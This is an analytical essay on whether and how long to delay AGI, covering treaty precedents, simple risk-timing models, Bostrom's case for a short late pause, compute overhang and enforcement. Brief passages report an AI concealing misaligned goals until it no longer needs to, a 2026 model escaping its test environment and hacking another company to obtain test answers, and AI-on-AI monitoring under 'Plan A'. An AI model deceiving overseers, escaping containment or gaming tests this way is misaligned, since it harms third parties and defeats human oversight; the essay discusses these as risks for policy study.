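A sceptic could argue that governments mostly give up weapons they do not much want. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology in advance, but armies had many other ways to disable soldiers. Nuclear weapons are much more valuable, and SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025.

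There are exceptions. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then, the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so South Africa had less need for them. Germany, Japan and many other countries could have built nuclear weapons and never did, though American protection made that choice easier.

States seem more willing to forgo a weapon than to surrender one. This is encouraging for a ban on AGI, since nobody would have to give up an existing AGI. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries with the most to lose from a ban keep their weapons. A ban on AGI would require the United States and China, the countries most likely to build it, to accept the same limits as everyone else.

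Governments that banned AGI would also have to give up a valuable commercial product. Nuclear power shows that regulation can hold back a useful civilian technology for a long time. American utilities started almost no new reactors between the late 1970s and the 2010s because costs had risen, partly due to stricter safety rules. But they could burn coal and gas instead, and other countries kept building reactors. Under an AGI ban, most businesses might be satisfied with today's AI, but a government that expected its rival to build AGI in secret would not be.

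## Whether the time gained lowers the risk

A few extra years make AGI safer only if people use them well. Researchers could work on keeping AGI under control, governments could build institutions able to handle it, and both could prepare defences against whatever a non-compliant developer builds. Meanwhile, other dangers would accumulate and the rules might break down.

### What research and institutions gain from waiting

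Nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the danger from AGI, so the claim that safety needs years is based on argument. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Developers therefore can't rely on finding and fixing each failure through testing. They will probably also change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to abandon some training runs and start again. Kokotajlo expects the safety work to take far longer than three months and probably more than a year.

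However, time may be worth much less without more capable models to study. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. Researchers had seen the individual behaviours before, but this model combined them in a real attack. If AI development had stopped a few years earlier, researchers would have had to guess at such failures.

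Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as capable as humans and 100 times as fast, might plausibly do it in a few years. That is a large part of the case for allowing AGI before superintelligence. But Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects humans working with AI on it to converge on wrong answers. Plan A would keep the AIs in secure data centres and have AIs from other companies watch them. These measures might stop an escape, but they would not guarantee that people could spot a subtle mistake in the research.

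Giving institutions more time is easier to justify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, including about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. If that century of progress took five years, a three-year treaty negotiation would span 60 years' worth of change. But governments can also waste time, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors after more than 50 years.

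### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose that launching AGI today would cause a catastrophe with probability p, and that safety work lowers this risk at a rate of k a year. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add b for each year of delay. After T years, the total risk is roughly

p × e^(−kT) + bT

Waiting helps while the AI risk falls faster than the other risks build up. It stops helping after

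T = ln(kp/b) / k

years. With p = 0.2, k = 0.2 and b = 0.004, that is about 11.5 years, and the total risk falls from 20% to about 7%. With b = 0.02, the best delay is only 3.5 years and the risk falls only to 17%. In that case, a delay of more than eight years would be worse than none.

The table keeps p at 0.2 and varies the rate of safety progress.

| Safety progress, k | Best delay if b = 0.004 | Best delay if b = 0.02 |
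|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | None | None |
| 0.05 | 18 years | None |
| 0.1 | 16 years | None |
| 0.2 | 11.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6.4 years | 3.2 years |

Fast progress finishes the job early, and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. The longest useful delays lie in between.

Non-compliant developers raise b. One contributor to Plan A estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, or around 1% a year. If half of such projects ended in catastrophe, b would rise from 0.004 to 0.009. The best delay would then fall from 11.5 years to 7.5, so a delay of several years would still be worthwhile.

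The remaining AI risk at the best moment to stop waiting is b/k, which is 2% in the first example and 10% in the second. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighed AI risk against background dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The model treats k as constant, although research might stall without new AI systems to study or speed up once AI could help. It also assumes that people know the risks in advance, when in practice they could change the launch date as they learned more. It leaves out the good that AGI might do and assumes that a delay never makes the eventual launch more dangerous.

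### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today, setting aside future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that chance would have to be below 33%.

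The next version allows safety to improve. If p₀ is the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

t = ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)) / r

This has much the same form as the small model, with ordinary deaths in place of other catastrophes. The table lists some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

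| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Bostrom's model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

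The formula also overstates how many people die during a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Putting 0.8% into the formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still several years.

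Bostrom's advice on when to pause depends less on these numbers. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. The best time to pause would therefore be after developers have AGI but before they deploy it widely, and the pause would usually last months or a few years. In many versions of the model, it's worth reaching AGI sooner to leave time for this pause.

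If nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, Bostrom recommends setting a policy for when to launch it instead of a fixed date. Developers would launch early if the system kept passing safety tests and wait longer if it kept failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A late pause would be hard to enforce. The leading developer might be able to pause for only a few months before losing its lead, and rivals would have the most to gain by carrying on. Bostrom suggests the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. The two countries would need to prepare those inspections years in advance, so even people who accept Bostrom's argument have a reason to want work on verification now.

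In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström regards Bostrom's position as accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper's conclusions depend on odd assumptions that most readers would miss. A reply pointed out that the title mentions existing people, and that governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about people in other countries. That may describe how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they should risk human extinction on the same basis.

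Bostrom acknowledges that the paper doesn't settle what would be best overall or support any particular policy. He also thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI if people expected medical treatments that would soon cut age-related decline by 90%. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

### A sudden surge after a collapse

Delay can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into less careful countries, or exempt military projects and so move the work into secrecy. Chips or algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

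Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the computing power that would accumulate under Plan A "dry tinder". By 2040, that computing power could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to a day or less.

A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that more compute can't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. If such steps made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would still take at least five weeks with any amount of compute. If they made up only a hundredth, it would take about four days in 2040. The "day or less" estimate is probably too extreme, but a few weeks would still leave governments very little time to respond.

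The surge could favour whoever cheated, because a cheat could choose when to use the banned algorithms and prepare its defences beforehand. Other governments would know this and might be tempted to break the deal first. The number of companies and countries able to start a rapid explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

China in particular would start any new race in a stronger position. Forethought puts China's share of world compute at 8% before the deal and 20% in 2040, and China would have caught up on algorithms. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, though he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

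How much the surge matters depends on how dangerous an unregulated race would have been. If that race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race after a failed deal could hardly be worse. But if the danger would have been 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, building up compute could make an explosion possible.

The main remedies are to freeze the supply of chips or make new data centres easy for a rival to destroy. Davidson would also train AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for ways around the inspections, and keep each country's armed forces away from the data centres it has abroad. A chip freeze seems safer to start with, because it limits the surge even if leaders back down. But Bostrom warns that a pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

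### The political costs of enforcement

The powers used to enforce a delay could be dangerous even if nobody cheats. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a former UK government official, arguing that Plan A "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He notes that inspectors would tap data-centre networks and officials could shut down 90% of training compute. He thinks the plan covers catching cheats in far more detail than preventing officials from abusing these powers.

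The AI Futures Project replies that the American government can already see inside data centres, take control of companies through emergency powers and block their models with export controls. The June 2026 action against Anthropic supports this. But powers that officials use routinely, with permanent equipment and staff, are easier to abuse than those they rarely use. Plan A would let the public and other countries see much of what only governments and companies can see now, though Krier doubts that China would let its public see what its regulators were doing.

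Publishing research should at least reduce the need to spy on researchers. An agreement that bans research would require much closer monitoring of them. Scher, for example, proposes monitoring software on work computers. The burden would also grow with time. Astral Codex Ten warns that completely stopping chips and algorithms from improving could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

Power would also concentrate in a few governments. Under Plan A, the United States and China would set the pace, and Astral Codex Ten describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* objects that the plan has much more detail about making compute visible than about how to decide what to allow. Without agreed tests for when to resume, leaders could end the pause for political reasons or keep extending it. Bostrom worries that they would keep extending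 it, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence wouldn't save them all at once, but even a small chance of saving many of them sooner matters a lot. Plan A tries to reduce this loss by allowing human-level AI, which it predicts will cure diseases and cause enormous economic growth in the 2030s. Krier finds the growth forecasts implausible. Halting AI at today's level would postpone more of the benefits, though Kokotajlo thinks current AI alone could change society as much as the internet did over 20 years.

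### A decade or several decades

The AI Futures Project believes that people can slow superintelligence but not hold it off indefinitely, according to Axios. Its case for a delay of roughly a decade rests mainly on how briefly agreements last. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal, which held for barely two years. The American and Russian nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026. Other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics, also grow over time.

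MIRI is prepared to wait decades because it thinks the problem is much harder. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered to be far more intelligent. Their view leads to a long wait in the small model, where the best delay is about 50 years with p = 0.95, k = 0.05 and b = 0.004. If the agreement were fragile enough to raise b to 0.02, the best delay would fall to roughly 20 years.

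By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a longer pause could reduce the risk further. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. If the risk were 60% without the plan and fell by the same proportion each year to reach 15% after ten years, an eleventh year would lower it by about two more percentage points.

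But an eleventh year would also give the agreement more time to collapse. One contributor estimated a 50% chance that it would seriously weaken or collapse by 2040, which is about 7% a year. If a collapse made catastrophe 30 percentage points more likely, the extra year would add about two points of risk and cancel the gain. So the right length for the delay depends as much on how stable the agreement is as on how hard the safety problem is.

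The two camps could still cooperate at first, since both would begin by counting and monitoring chips. Plan A allows the pause to continue if the safety research fails, and Soares thinks the plan might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. The camps would later disagree about whether to build human-level AI for safety research, which MIRI considers too dangerous and the AI Futures Project considers the best use of the delay.

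### Defence against a late violator

Suppose a hidden project builds AGI after ten years of restraint. In the Plan A branch described earlier, the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and the rest of the world has about 400 times as many. If both sides' AI is about equally capable, the rest of the world should be able to find and fix most software flaws before the project exploits them.

Biological weapons would be harder to counter. Kokotajlo thinks attackers may have the advantage, because defenders might have to protect billions of people from a single release. A 400-fold lead in computing power wouldn't help much if nobody had stockpiled protective equipment or built factories that could make vaccines quickly.

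The majority would be in much more danger if the violator went on to build superintelligence, but a small project should take longer to do so. If it had 1/200 of the lawful sector's research compute, and each tenfold cut in compute slowed progress fivefold, an intelligence explosion that would take lawful developers two weeks would take the violator about a year and a half. Governments could use that time to find and stop the project, or to build superintelligence first with their own compute and the banned algorithms. Building it first would lead to the rushed launch that the delay was meant to prevent.

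Under MIRI's halt, a rushed launch would be harder because the majority would have fewer chips and weaker AI. But a small hidden project would be a greater threat, so MIRI's plan depends more on finding it early and destroying it if necessary.

A late violator could also use any safety research that others had published. That would make an accident less likely but would not stop the violator from using AGI to seize power. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk. For instance, if a technique cut the risk of a launch from 50% to 10%, a government that had been too frightened to cheat might go ahead.
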